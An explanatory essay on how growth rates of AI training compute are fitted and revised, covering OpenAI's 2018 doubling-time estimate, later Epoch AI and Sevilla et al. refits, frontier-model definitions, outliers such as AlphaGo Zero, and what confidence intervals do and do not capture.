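# Why past growth rates of AI training compute and other AI inputs get revised, and how to score forecasts against them

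## How a growth rate is fitted to a list of AI models

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. Epoch AI estimates that AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that helped start the deep learning boom, took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, and that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly a billion times as many. Researchers summarize this rise as a growth rate, usually a factor of four or five per year for leading models. That figure has changed several times, even for years long past, partly because of what AI developers did and partly because researchers changed how they counted.

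Most of the figures come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021 that tracks AI development. Its database covers over 3,500 models from 1950 onwards. The database began with *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which collected 123 "milestone" systems and estimated the compute used to train each. That paper had 98 compute estimates for models from 2010 onwards, and by May 2024 Epoch AI had 333. Researchers usually fit growth rates to a subset of the models, either notable models, which meet criteria such as many citations or wide use, or frontier models, which Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines as those among the ten largest by training compute when they were released.

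Even the compute figure for a single model depends on counting conventions. Epoch AI counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP, includes the compute of any base model that a developer built on, and records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. Sevilla and colleagues counted only the final training run because papers rarely report earlier trial runs. If a developer doesn't publish a total, Epoch AI estimates it from the chips and the training time, or from the model's design and data.

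Forecasters want the rate because training compute has correlated with capability. Epoch AI, in a review with data to May 2024, called compute the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities and recommended 4–5x/year as the baseline for expected future growth. It also checked that rate against past models. Starting from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of May 2020, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, growth of 4x/year gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and growth of 5x/year gives 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵. This test is not independent, because GPT-4 was among the models used to fit the 4–5x/year rate. Epoch AI also ran a fairer test, using only models from before GPT-3, and got 3.2x/year for notable models and 6.9x/year for frontier models. Extrapolated from GPT-3 to March 2023, those two rates give about 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which differ by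 almost a factor of nine after less than three years.

Other people's forecasts rely on the same data, so a revised growth rate matters well beyond the publication that first reported it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) uses Epoch AI's notable models to project how many models will pass given compute thresholds by 2028. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites the fourfold to fivefold annual growth as an example of trend extrapolation.

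### From a list to a rate

The standard method is a log-linear fit. The researcher takes the base-10 logarithm of each model's training compute, plots it against the release date, and draws the straight line with the smallest total squared vertical distance to the points. On this scale steady multiplication becomes a steady climb. If tᵢ is a model's release date in years, yᵢ the logarithm of its compute, and a bar marks an average over the list, the slope of the line is

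b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

in orders of magnitude (OOM, factors of ten) per year. The growth rate is then 10ᵇ per year.

Some authors quote a doubling time instead. A doubling time of d months equals a growth rate of 2^(12/d) per year, so six months is 4x/year and twelve months is 2x/year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard uses all three units for the training compute of frontier language models (here the five largest, not ten), which has grown 5x/year since 2020, or 0.7 OOM/year, doubling every 5.2 months.

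Rounding a doubling time can noticeably change the corresponding annual growth rate. Shortening the doubling time from six months to five raises the rate from 4x/year to 5.3x/year. Sevilla and colleagues reported a doubling time of 5.6 months for 2010–2022 in their results and "approximately every 6 months" in their abstract. The first is 4.4x/year and the second 4x/year, a difference that compounds to a factor of 1.6 over five years.

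### Four reasons for a rate to move

The fitted growth rate depends on which models are on the list, the compute value recorded for each, the period and type of curve the researcher chooses, and what developers have built since the last fit. Only the last factor reflects a change in AI development itself, rather than in the data or method.

The choice of models can change the fitted growth rate a lot. Using the same database on the same date, Epoch AI found growth of 3.7x/year for the largest models as picked by its earlier rule and 5.3x/year for the running top ten.

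The fitted growth rate also depends on the period and the shape of the curve. A single straight line through the top-ten models of 2010 to May 2024 rises 5.3x/year. When Epoch AI allowed the line to bend once, it bent around 2018 and rose only 4.2x/year after that. Epoch AI excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero from this second fit. DeepMind published these two Go-playing systems in 2017, and they had used far more compute than anything else of their time. Including them lowers the later rate to 3.3x/year.

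The estimate for AlphaGo Zero has since changed. Sevilla and colleagues cited a 2021 analysis by Lyzhov, according to which GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. That puts AlphaGo Zero at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. In a later table of notable models, Epoch AI lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is about 300 times less and below several systems from 2016. Epoch AI doesn't explain the difference in the table. One guess is that the definition of training compute changed. Most of the compute went into simulated games that generated the training data, and leaving those out would give a far lower count. The revision affects only the estimate of the compute DeepMind used in 2017, but it means that AlphaGo Zero, which once changed the whole fitted trend, is no longer an outlier.

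In February 2025, by contrast, xAI released Grok 3 and OpenAI released GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's table lists them at 3.5 × 10²⁶ and 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about seven and four times the largest earlier entry. These are also estimates, but if they are even roughly right, the series rose because two companies had run much bigger training jobs.

### Five models, one a year

Suppose five models appear one year apart, and each takes four times the compute of the one before. The fit is exact, with a slope of 0.602 OOM/year, or 4x/year. A researcher then learns that one of the compute estimates was half what it should have been, and doubles it.

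| Release year | Training compute (FLOP) | Years from the middle of the list | Fitted rate after doubling this estimate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.0 × 10²³ | −2 | 3.5x/year |
| 2021 | 4.0 × 10²³ | −1 | 3.7x/year |
| 2022 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 0 | 4.0x/year |
| 2023 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | +1 | 4.3x/year |
| 2024 | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | +2 | 4.6x/year |

Doubling a value adds 0.301 to its base-10 logarithm. The slope formula multiplies that by the model's distance from the average date and divides by the sum of all the squared distances, here 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10. Doubling the 2024 model's value raises the slope by 2 × 0.301 / 10 = 0.06 OOM/year, which brings the growth rate to about 4.6x/year. The 2022 model is at the average date, so doubling its value shifts the whole line up a little without changing the slope.

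By the same arithmetic, an error in the oldest model's compute shifts the fitted rate as much as an equal error in the newest model's, but in the opposite direction. In practice the newest models are the main problem, because outsiders know least about them. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) found no training compute in the public record for 19 of 27 closed systems, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. Epoch AI grades the estimates that do exist. Its 90% interval is a factor of 3 either way for "confident" values, 10 for "likely" ones and about 31 for "speculative" ones, which include GPT-4's. If the 2024 model in the example is also speculative, the fitted rate could be anything from 2x/year to 8x/year, even with the other four values known exactly.

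Forecasts also extend the fitted line from its most recent end, so an error there affects both the forecast's starting point and its slope. With the 2024 value doubled, the extrapolation for 2027 is 2.3 times higher than before.

Even if nobody corrects this error, its effect on the fitted growth rate shrinks as newer models are added. Suppose five more models arrive, one a year, all on the original 4x/year path. The 2024 model is then close to the middle of a list of ten, and its doubled value changes the fitted rate by less than 0.02x/year. The fitted rate therefore falls from 4.6x/year in 2024 to 4.0x/year in 2029, though growth never slowed and no model's estimate changed.

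A real slowdown can lower the fitted growth rate by about as much as a revised estimate does. If the developers' 2025 model is no larger than the 2024 one, the fit over six models drops from 4x/year to 3.3x/year. If instead no new model is released and a researcher halves the estimate for the 2024 model, the fit over five models drops to 3.5x/year. To tell the two cases apart, a reader needs the list of models and their values from both dates, not just the published rates.

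### What a confidence interval covers

Published growth rates usually come with a confidence interval, often from a bootstrap. A bootstrap draws models at random from the list, putting each one back after the draw, until it has a new list of the same length. Some models appear in the new list more than once and others not at all. It then fits the line to the new list and repeats the whole procedure, typically a thousand times. The middle 90% or 95% of the slopes form the interval.

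This works well for measuring how much the rate depends on which models happen to be on the list. Epoch AI estimated a rate of 4.1x/year for notable models from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. For the period after February 2022 alone, with fewer models and a little over two years of data, the rate was 4.4x/year, with an interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. OpenAI's five flagship GPT models alone gave 10.9x/year, with an interval of 4.0x to 62.6x. Epoch AI rightly preferred the longer list of all OpenAI's top models, which gave 5.3x/year.

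The interval leaves out errors in the estimates themselves, as the invented example shows. The five points lie exactly on a line, so any resample with at least two different models gives 4x/year, and the interval runs from 4.0x to 4.0x. It would be just as narrow if the 2024 value were a wild guess that happened to fall on the line. If the researcher instead made a faulty assumption throughout, say about how efficiently developers run their chips, and it inflated the estimates by a further 10% each year, the points would still lie exactly on a line. The fitted rate would then be 4.4x/year, and the interval would run from 4.4x to 4.4x.

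Sevilla and colleagues allowed for errors in the estimates by multiplying each value in each of their 1,000 resamples by a separate random factor between ½ and 2, a range they took from comparing two estimation methods on a few papers. This treats the errors as independent, so they largely cancel over a long list, but errors with a common cause don't cancel this way. If one method doubles both the 2023 and the 2024 value in the example, the rate becomes 4.9x/year. On a list of hundreds of models, a method that overstates the values for all the recent models with undisclosed compute would also make the fitted line steeper. For its later fit to 428 notable models, Epoch AI computed the interval from the standard error of the slope and stated that it assumed the estimates are unbiased. That fit gave 4.7x/year with an interval of 4.3x to 5.2x, although the headline on the same page gives 4.4x/year.

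Resampling also doesn't add models missing from the list. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that their selection favoured academic publications, papers in English and models they considered notable. They expected that adding little-cited, low-budget models evenly across the years would lower the fitted line without changing its slope. But a real search would add models unevenly. For the decades before 2010, they expected it to add mostly small models from the later years, because older papers are harder to find, and so to make measured growth slightly slower. For recent years, they expected it to make measured growth faster, because compute had been growing faster among smaller models than among the very largest.

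The two rules for picking the largest models give growth rates whose 90% intervals do not overlap, although both use the same database. Epoch AI reported 3.7x/year (3.4x to 4.0x) under the earlier rule and 5.3x/year (4.9x to 5.7x) for the top ten. Each interval fairly describes the sampling error for its own list. A forecaster who does not know which list will be in use when the question closes needs a range wide enough for both.

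## OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time of 2018 and its recalculation

Researchers today cite fourfold to fivefold annual growth, which is much slower than the rate that first drew wide attention. In OpenAI's blog post *AI and compute* (16 May 2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or 11.5x/year. In February 2022, Sevilla and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months, or 4.3x/year. Over five years, the first rate multiplies compute by about 200,000 and the second by about 1,500. Most of the gap comes from the different years each fit covers, but that doesn't mean compute growth slowed by that much.

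### Fifteen systems from 2012 to 2017

Amodei and Hernandez picked results that were fairly well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough published detail to estimate that compute. Fifteen systems met those conditions. The series starts with AlexNet in 2012 and ends with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, in December 2017. The systems in between include Google's neural translation system, OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota, and image classifiers such as VGG.

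OpenAI estimated compute either from the model's design and data or from the chips and the training time, two methods that Sevilla and colleagues later adopted. For the second method, OpenAI usually assumed that the chips ran at a third of their peak speed. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. (A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day, or about 10²⁰ FLOP.) Among OpenAI's worked examples, the estimates differ most for Neural Architecture Search, a 2016 project, at 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days.

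Some estimates needed more guesswork, such as the one for Google's translation system. Its published training run used about 2.5 petaflop/s-days, but the production model used 100 to 1,000 times more data and made one pass through it instead of ten. That means 10 to 100 times more compute, so Amodei and Hernandez multiplied by 32, roughly the geometric mean of 10 and 100, and entered 79 petaflop/s-days.

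OpenAI aimed to estimate each system's training compute within a factor of two or three, and errors of that size don't change the basic result. Compute rose 300,000-fold in the 61 months from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, which is about 18 doublings. If the estimates for both systems were off by a factor of three in opposite directions, the doubling time would still be between 2.9 and 4.1 months.

The choice of systems matters more. Amodei and Hernandez left six influential results that had needed little compute out of the fit, and listed them in an appendix to the post. One is *Attention is all you need*, the June 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, slightly less than VGG had in 2014 and roughly 20,000 times less than AlphaGo Zero. Adding these results would lower the line, but it's hard to say how the slope would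 change. The transformer paper would flatten the line by lowering its recent end, while the other five results, from 2013 and 2014, would steepen it by lowering its early end.

### A correction without new data

OpenAI's post originally gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, which was later corrected to 3.4. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), published the day after the post, quotes the original wording. The correction also changed the doubling time under Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals, from 18 months to two years. This reduced the post's figure for how much compute would have grown since 2012 at the pace of Moore's law from a factor of 12 to a factor of 7.

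OpenAI probably changed the doubling time from 3.5 to 3.4 months to correct a rounding error, without refitting the trend. The original chart caption, which AI Impacts copied, gave the fitted line's doubling time as 3.43 months. Someone seems to have rounded this to 3.5 in the opening paragraph. The footnote in the current version gives 3.4, and the 300,000-fold increase is the same in both versions. The correction raises annual growth from 10.8x to 11.5x, a difference that compounds to a factor of 1.4 over five years. Elsewhere the post describes the same trend as roughly tenfold growth a year.

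The date of the change is uncertain. The blog of the Brain Networks Laboratory, a university group, quotes OpenAI's corrected wording under the date 17 May 2018, but the laboratory may have updated the page later. AI Impacts' entry from the same day has the old wording, and AI Impacts still gives 3.5 months in its own summary too. A reader who saw both 3.5 and 3.4 could easily mistake the difference for a slight acceleration.

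In November 2019, OpenAI extended the series back to 1959 by adding older systems. It found a doubling time of about two years up to 2012 and kept its estimate of 3.4 months for the period since.

### GPT-3 on the trend line and far below it

OpenAI had argued in 2018 that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon. In *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), Alex Lyzhov added compute estimates for seven newer models to OpenAI's chart. GPT-3 used only 1.5 times AlphaGo Zero's compute, so the record for training compute had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times between 2015 and 2018. Returning to OpenAI's trend line would have required a training run about 100 times the size of GPT-3's, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

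This result depended partly on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program of 2019. Lyzhov estimated its compute at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, about the same as AlphaGo Zero's. A commenter pointed to an older estimate of 2.4 × 10²⁴, which had suggested that the trend was still roughly on course. The older estimate assumed that DeepMind had trained 600 agents for 14 days each, while Lyzhov assumed 12 agents for 44 days. Lyzhov replied that DeepMind had added the agents one after another and trained all of them within the 14 days it announced. That seems the better reading, because the newer agents branched off from older ones and soon far outplayed them. Another commenter noticed that Lyzhov had mixed up chips and circuit boards, and lowered his figure to 6 × 10²², a fortieth of the older estimate.

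In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) extended OpenAI's trend line to see how long it could last. When GPT-3 was released, the line was at 20,000 petaflop/s-days, but GPT-3 had taken about 3,600 to train. By the end of 2021 the line had passed a million petaflop/s-days, which would have cost over $450 million at Google's cloud prices. If the trend continued, training the largest model in June 2026 would cost more than the gross domestic product (GDP) of the United States. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, that date would only move to May 2027. Lohn and Musser inferred that growth had to fall below the line within two or three years at the latest, and perhaps already had.

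*On AI and Compute* summarizes a similar argument by Ben Garfinkel that if such a huge increase in compute lay behind the recent progress in AI, progress couldn't continue at that pace. Both arguments are less urgent if the true growth rate was lower.

Lyzhov took GPT-3 as evidence of a severe slowdown. Lohn and Musser wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, though they also took its shortfall as a hint of slowing. The two accounts don't conflict over how much compute GPT-3 used, but Lyzhov mainly compared it with the previous record, AlphaGo Zero, while Lohn and Musser compared it with the fitted line.

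AlphaGo Zero was far above Lohn and Musser's trend line. If the line stood at 20,000 petaflop/s-days in May 2020 and doubled every 3.4 months, it stood at only about 36 in October 2017, when AlphaGo Zero used around 1,700. This is why GPT-3 could barely exceed the old record yet be only eight months behind the line. If Lohn and Musser had started their extrapolation from AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 would have fallen short by a factor of about 270 rather than 5.5. The result of such a comparison depends on where the extrapolation starts as well as on the growth rate.

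Lyzhov's factor of 1.5 also depends on which version of the data is used for AlphaGo Zero's compute. Epoch AI later listed a much lower value, 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. With that value, GPT-3 would have used about 460 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and the doubling time between the two would be 3.5 months. This doesn't show that OpenAI's trend continued, because AlphaGo Zero would then no longer be the record holder of 2017.

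### The same years with twice as many models

Sevilla and colleagues used a larger database and covered a longer period than OpenAI, and either difference could have produced their slower rate. To separate the two effects, they refitted the trend using only their data from OpenAI's window, which ran from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero in December 2017. They also split the models into "large-scale" ones, which used an exceptional amount of compute for their time, and "regular-scale" ones. The table compares their fits with OpenAI's, with 95% intervals in brackets.

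| Period | Models | Doubling time (months) | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2017, OpenAI's fit | 15 | 3.4 | 11.5x/year |
| Sept 2012 to Dec 2017 | all 31 | 3.7 (2.8 to 6.2) | 9.5x/year |
| | 24 regular-scale | 4.5 (3.2 to 7.8) | 6.3x/year |
| | 7 large-scale, from Sept 2015 | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.5) | 16x/year |
| Dec 2017 to Feb 2022 | all 62 | 4.5 (3.3 to 7.1) | 6.3x/year |
| | 47 regular-scale | 4.2 (3.1 to 6.0) | 7.2x/year |
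| | 15 large-scale | 8.7 (5.4 to 14.6) | 2.6x/year |
| Sept 2012 to Feb 2022 | all 93 | 5.7 (4.9 to 6.8) | 4.3x/year |
| | 72 regular-scale | 5.7 (5.0 to 6.8) | 4.3x/year |

Using twice as many models from OpenAI's period changed the estimate little. The doubling time rose from 3.4 to 3.7 months, and the annual rate fell from 11.5x to 9.5x. Extending the period to February 2022 lowered the annual rate to 4.3x. The fitted slope fell from 1.06 to 0.98 and then to 0.63 OOM/year, so the larger sample explains about a fifth of the total drop and the longer period about four fifths. OpenAI's figure was a fair description of its own period, since a differently assembled list of models nearly reproduces it.

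In the table, the doubling time is 3.7 months up to December 2017 and 4.5 months afterward, so the table doesn't show that growth became much slower. The doubling time for the whole period, 5.7 months, is longer than that of either part. If the trend had changed only in its growth rate in December 2017, the doubling time for the whole period would be about 4.0 months.

The remaining difference comes from a drop in level between the two parts. The line fitted to the earlier models ends at about 1 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the line fitted to the later ones starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, a twentieth of that. Developers didn't suddenly shrink their training runs that much. The drop probably arises partly because a few very large runs at the end of 2017 pulled up the end of the first line. The mix of models may also have changed. Sevilla and colleagues selected models from 2020 onwards by judgment because it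 was too early to apply their usual criteria. The drop makes a single line through both parts less steep. Part of the fall from 9.5x to 4.3x therefore reflects which models are on the list, even though it appears when the period is extended.

The revised rate would have pushed Lohn and Musser's dates back by years. If training compute doubled every 5.7 months from GPT-3's actual level and prices stayed constant, the largest model would cost more than US GDP around 2031 instead of June 2026. They would still have been right that such growth must end, but their case that it would end within two or three years would have been much weaker.

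### One slowing trend or two separate ones

Sevilla and colleagues saw two possible explanations for the gap. One is that all models followed a single trend, which slowed after 2017 from a doubling time of about four months to about five. The other is that companies began training a separate class of very large models in late 2015, while the compute used for other models kept growing at its earlier rate. In that case, OpenAI would have fitted one line to both groups, and the very large models would have made it too steep because they appear only near the end of the period it studied.

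They favoured two trends because Lyzhov had found that a single trend didn't extend past 2017, and that a separate, slower trend for large models fitted the later years better. They also thought that a sharp break in funding explained the large models, and cited outside cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3.

Neither reason is strong. Sevilla and colleagues already had the data for 2018 to 2022 when they divided the models into two groups, and they first chose the large ones by eye, so a good fit to those years isn't a successful prediction. The cost estimates suggest that DeepMind spent unusual sums on its game-playing systems, but the estimates fall from 2017 to 2020, which is strange for a new trend driven by growing budgets. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't tell without inside knowledge whether these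 projects continued a trend or belonged to a different category.

They also wrote that either the longer period or the separation of the large models would be enough to explain the difference from OpenAI's result. Their own fits support this only for the longer period. Removing the seven large models from OpenAI's window lengthens the doubling time from 3.7 to 4.5 months, well short of 5.7. Over the full period, removing the large models makes no difference. The drop in level also remains, because the line for regular-scale models also falls by a factor of about five at the end of 2017.

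The data available in 2022 settled little about whether growth had slowed. For all models, the doubling-time intervals of 2.8 to 6.2 months before the end of 2017 and 3.3 to 7.1 months afterwards overlap almost entirely, so the general trend may not have slowed at all. The intervals for regular-scale models overlap just as much, which is consistent with either steady growth or a sizeable change. Only the large-scale models show a clear change, from a doubling time of 3.0 months (2.1 to 3.5) before to 8.7 months (5.4 to 14.6) after. That comparison rests on 7 models before and 15 after, and on a grouping made after the fact, but it agrees with Lyzhov's simpler observation that the record had hardly risen.

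The two explanations implied different future growth rates. If a single trend had slowed to a 4.5-month doubling time, compute would keep growing about 6.3x/year. If the largest models followed a separate trend, compute at the top would grow only about 2.6x/year. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimates that the running top ten grew 4.2x/year after 2018, with a 90% interval of 3.6x to 4.9x, which excludes both rates. The comparison is rough because a running top ten is neither the full list nor the large-scale group of 2022.

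The later analysis supports a slowdown among the largest models. Epoch AI's 80% interval for the date of the slowdown runs from October 2016 to August 2019, which includes the month when OpenAI published its post. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* also describes steep growth through most of the 2010s and slower growth at the start of the 2020s. In a separate 2023 analysis, Andrew Lohn found that growth had slowed after about 2017, but he used Epoch AI's data, so his result isn't an independent check.

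## How redefining "frontier" changed the measured trend

Whether growth has slowed among the largest models depends on which models count as the largest. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues found that the compute of their large-scale models had grown by about 2.3x/year since late 2015. In 2024, Epoch AI reported 5.3x/year for frontier models since 2010, which is twice the older rate in orders of magnitude (0.72 against 0.36 OOM/year). In the same analysis, Epoch AI found that growth at the frontier had slowed around 2018, so the higher figure does not mean that developers had sped up.

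Under the 2022 definition of "frontier", Epoch AI's 2024 data give a growth rate of 3.7x/year. The increase from 2.3x to 3.7x reflects the earlier start, the two extra years and changes to the database since 2022. The increase from 3.7x to 5.3x comes from the new definition alone and accounts for about 43% of the total increase in OOM/year. Over fourteen years, the difference between 3.7x and 5.3x annual growth compounds to a factor of about 150.

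### Large for their time

The 2022 definition compares each model with others released around the same time. If y is the base-10 logarithm of a model's training compute, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the same logarithm among its contemporaries, the model's score is

Z = (y − m) / s

Sevilla and colleagues called a model large-scale if Z was at least 0.76. If the logarithms followed a bell curve, about 22% of models would pass.

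Sevilla and colleagues marked the models that seemed to stand apart on the chart, then chose a threshold of 0.76 because it picked out those models, not because a theory supported it. They gave the comparison window as 1.5 years on either side in the text but as two years in their table of definitions. They thought thirteen models, including OpenAI Five and the image generator DALL-E, could reasonably go on either side of the threshold.

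Lowering the threshold made little difference to the growth rate. For 2016 to 2022, a threshold of 0.76 gave 20 large-scale models and a doubling time of 10.3 months. A threshold of 0.6 gave 26 models and 10.7 months, and 0.54 gave 32 models and 11.6 months. These are growth rates of 2.2x, 2.2x and 2.0x/year, well within each other's confidence intervals. (The 2.3x figure comes from a slightly different list of 16 models, with a doubling time of 9.9 months.)

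A bigger weakness is that a model's status depends on all its contemporaries, including small ones, so it can change even when the model's own compute estimate does not. For example, suppose a period has eight models: one of 10²¹ FLOP, two each of 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴, and one of 10²⁵. The cut-off is about 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP, so the three largest qualify as large-scale. If a researcher then adds eight small models of 10²⁰ FLOP each, the cut-off falls to about 6.6 × 10²², and the two models of 10²³ also qualify. If instead the largest of the original eight turns out to have used ten times as much compute, the cut-off rises to 1.7 × 10²⁴ and the two models of 10²⁴ no longer qualify.

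### The ten largest so far

The 2024 definition, the running top ten, is steadier. In the example above, a "top three" would contain the same three models in all three cases. Epoch AI said it made the change partly because a running top ten is less sensitive to outliers and to models with little compute. It also found that the new list better matched its intuitive idea of a frontier model.

The new definition probably gives faster growth because a place in the top ten has become harder to get. Epoch AI's table of notable models has five entries from 2010 and about sixty from 2021. Early in the period, a fairly ordinary model could be among the ten largest to date, but by 2021 only an exceptional one could. The 2022 definition, by contrast, includes roughly the same share of models every year.

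Suppose that the training compute of typical models grows 4x/year, and that models in the top ten use about as much compute as a typical model at first but about 30 times as much ten years later. This widening gap adds 1.5 OOM, or 0.15 OOM/year, which raises the measured growth rate to 5.6x/year. Some of the widening is real, since a few companies did increase their compute faster than everyone else, but some may only reflect how many models Epoch AI has collected for each year, because the largest of sixty models will usually be further above the average than the largest of five.

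The choice of ten hardly affects the measured growth rate. Epoch AI repeated the fit for every list length from 5 to 20, and the rate stayed between 5.15x and 5.44x per year. The test did not cover other kinds of definition, and the switch from the 2022 definition changed the rate much more. The test also used one straight line from 2010 to 2024, although for every list length Epoch AI's statistical comparison favoured a line with a break in it.

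A separate Epoch AI analysis of what drives compute growth found growth of 4.2x per year since 2018, with 80% of its bootstrap results between 3.7x and 4.6x. Using the top 5 or top 15 made no significant difference, and starting in 2017 or 2019 didn't change the results much.

### How a late addition changes past top tens

A frontier model must be in the top ten at its release, but researchers work out that ranking afterwards from the current database, which Epoch AI updates daily. If Epoch AI adds a large model from 2021 today, that model takes a place in every top ten from its release until ten larger models have appeared. Any model that ranked tenth at its own release during that time drops to eleventh and no longer counts as frontier.

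FLAN 137B, a Google language model from September 2021, shows how this would work. Epoch AI's table puts it at 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than any earlier entry. If Epoch AI had missed it at first, two later models would each have ranked tenth by training compute at release: Google's ST-MoE (February 2022, 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP) and OpenAI's DALL·E 2 (April 2022, 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP). Adding FLAN 137B would move both to eleventh place, so the frontier list would gain one very large model and lose two smaller ones, raising its average for 2021 and 2022.

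The effect on the growth rate depends on the period fitted. In a fit from 2018 to May 2024, all three models come after the midpoint, so the change makes the line steeper. In a fit from 2020 to late 2026, they come before the midpoint, so it makes the line flatter. A corrected estimate can have the same effect as a new entry, since raising a model's compute estimate may push other models out of the frontier and lowering it may let them back in. Small models that Epoch AI finds late never change the trend this way, which is an advantage over the 2022 definition.

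### With and without AlphaGo

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are the clearest case of a few models changing the result. Leaving them out makes almost no difference when a single straight line is fitted from 2010 to May 2024, but it matters when the line is allowed to break. Epoch AI tried two kinds of break: a bend, where the slope changes but the line stays connected, and a jump, where a new line can start at a different level.

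Epoch AI compared the fits using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which falls as a fit gets closer to the data and rises with every extra parameter. Lower is better, but scores are comparable only between fits to the same set of AI models. The table gives the growth rate after the break, with 90% intervals, and the BIC.

| Models in the top ten | Bend in 2018 | Jump in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
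| With the two AlphaGo systems | 3.3x/year (2.8x to 4.1x), BIC 201.4 | 4.4x/year (3.7x to 5.3x), BIC 195.1 |
| Without them | 4.2x/year (3.6x to 4.9x), BIC 201.5 | 4.8x/year (3.8x to 6.0x), BIC 203.2 |

The usual comparison is between the growth rates from fits with a bend, which are 3.3x/year with the AlphaGo systems and 4.2x/year without them. This somewhat exaggerates the systems' effect, because a bend isn't the best fit when they are included. They sit far above the other models of 2017 and pull up the end of the first line. With a bend, the second line has to start at that height, so it rises more slowly. If the fit allows a jump, the second line can start lower. The fits with the lowest BIC in each row give nearly the same rate, 4.4x/year with the AlphaGo systems and 4.2x/year without them.

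In a later analysis, though, Epoch AI rejected downward jumps as an implausible description of the frontier. If such jumps are ruled out, the fit with the AlphaGo systems would have to be the bend at 3.3x/year. Decisions about outliers and the shape of the line therefore have to be made together.

Epoch AI argued for excluding the two systems because they are not typical of modern machine learning. DeepMind trained them by reinforcement learning, which here meant trial and error in simulated games. They could also distort the whole trend on their own, making growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. Sevilla and colleagues had similarly warned in 2022 against fitting trends to record-setting models, which they thought reflected expensive efforts to push the state of the art more than the general rise in compute.

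The argument for keeping the two AlphaGo systems in the data is that DeepMind did train them, and a forecaster who wants to predict the size of the next record needs to know that records can be far above the trend. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues by default excluded only outliers with little compute, because they were interested in the models that pushed the boundaries. Epoch AI's grounds for excluding the AlphaGo systems in 2024 also apply to other systems, such as AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which learned to play video games by reinforcement learning, but Epoch AI didn't exclude those. It seems to have excluded the AlphaGo systems mainly because they were so far from the trend line.

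Excluding outliers makes sense for estimating how fast the training compute of typical frontier models grows, but less sense for forecasting the largest single training run, because the next outlier will set that record.

Removing outliers also changes which other models count. Sevilla and colleagues had seven record-setting models for 2016 to 2022. When they removed AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, they had nine, because several later models then counted as records. The doubling time in their table fell from 8.5 months to 7.5, which means growth rose from 2.7x to 3.0x per year. (Their text describes the slower trend as a one-year doubling time, which doesn't match the table.) The effect is smaller in a running top ten because two outliers take up only two of the ten places.

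Epoch AI now lists much lower training compute values for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master. By these values, AlphaGo Zero was the fifth-largest notable model at its release, and AlphaGo Master, at 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, was the tenth. Including them in the fit would probably no longer change the trend much, and the published growth rate of 3.3x/year would be hard to reproduce from the current data.

### Measuring from the record

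*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) used a third definition of "frontier", keeping only the models in Epoch AI's data that had used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. A line with a bend fitted these models far better than a straight line. The difference in BIC was 32, and Lohn treated a difference of 5 to 10 as strong evidence. By another criterion, he put the chance that the straight line was better at one in fifty million.

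Epoch AI described this definition as more sensitive to outliers than its own, and that is easy to check. AlphaGo Zero's older value is about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, so after its release a model needed 2 × 10²² to qualify. Going by the other values in Epoch AI's current table, no model released in 2018 reached that level, and the next to do so was Nvidia's Megatron-BERT in September 2019. With AlphaGo Zero's newer value, the record in 2017 belonged to Google's translation system at 6.6 × 10²¹, and models such as GPT-2 would qualify easily. One revised estimate would fill a gap of almost two years in the list. (Epoch AI's footnote has Lohn using models "within 10%" of the record, which sounds like a much stricter cut-off than the one he used.)

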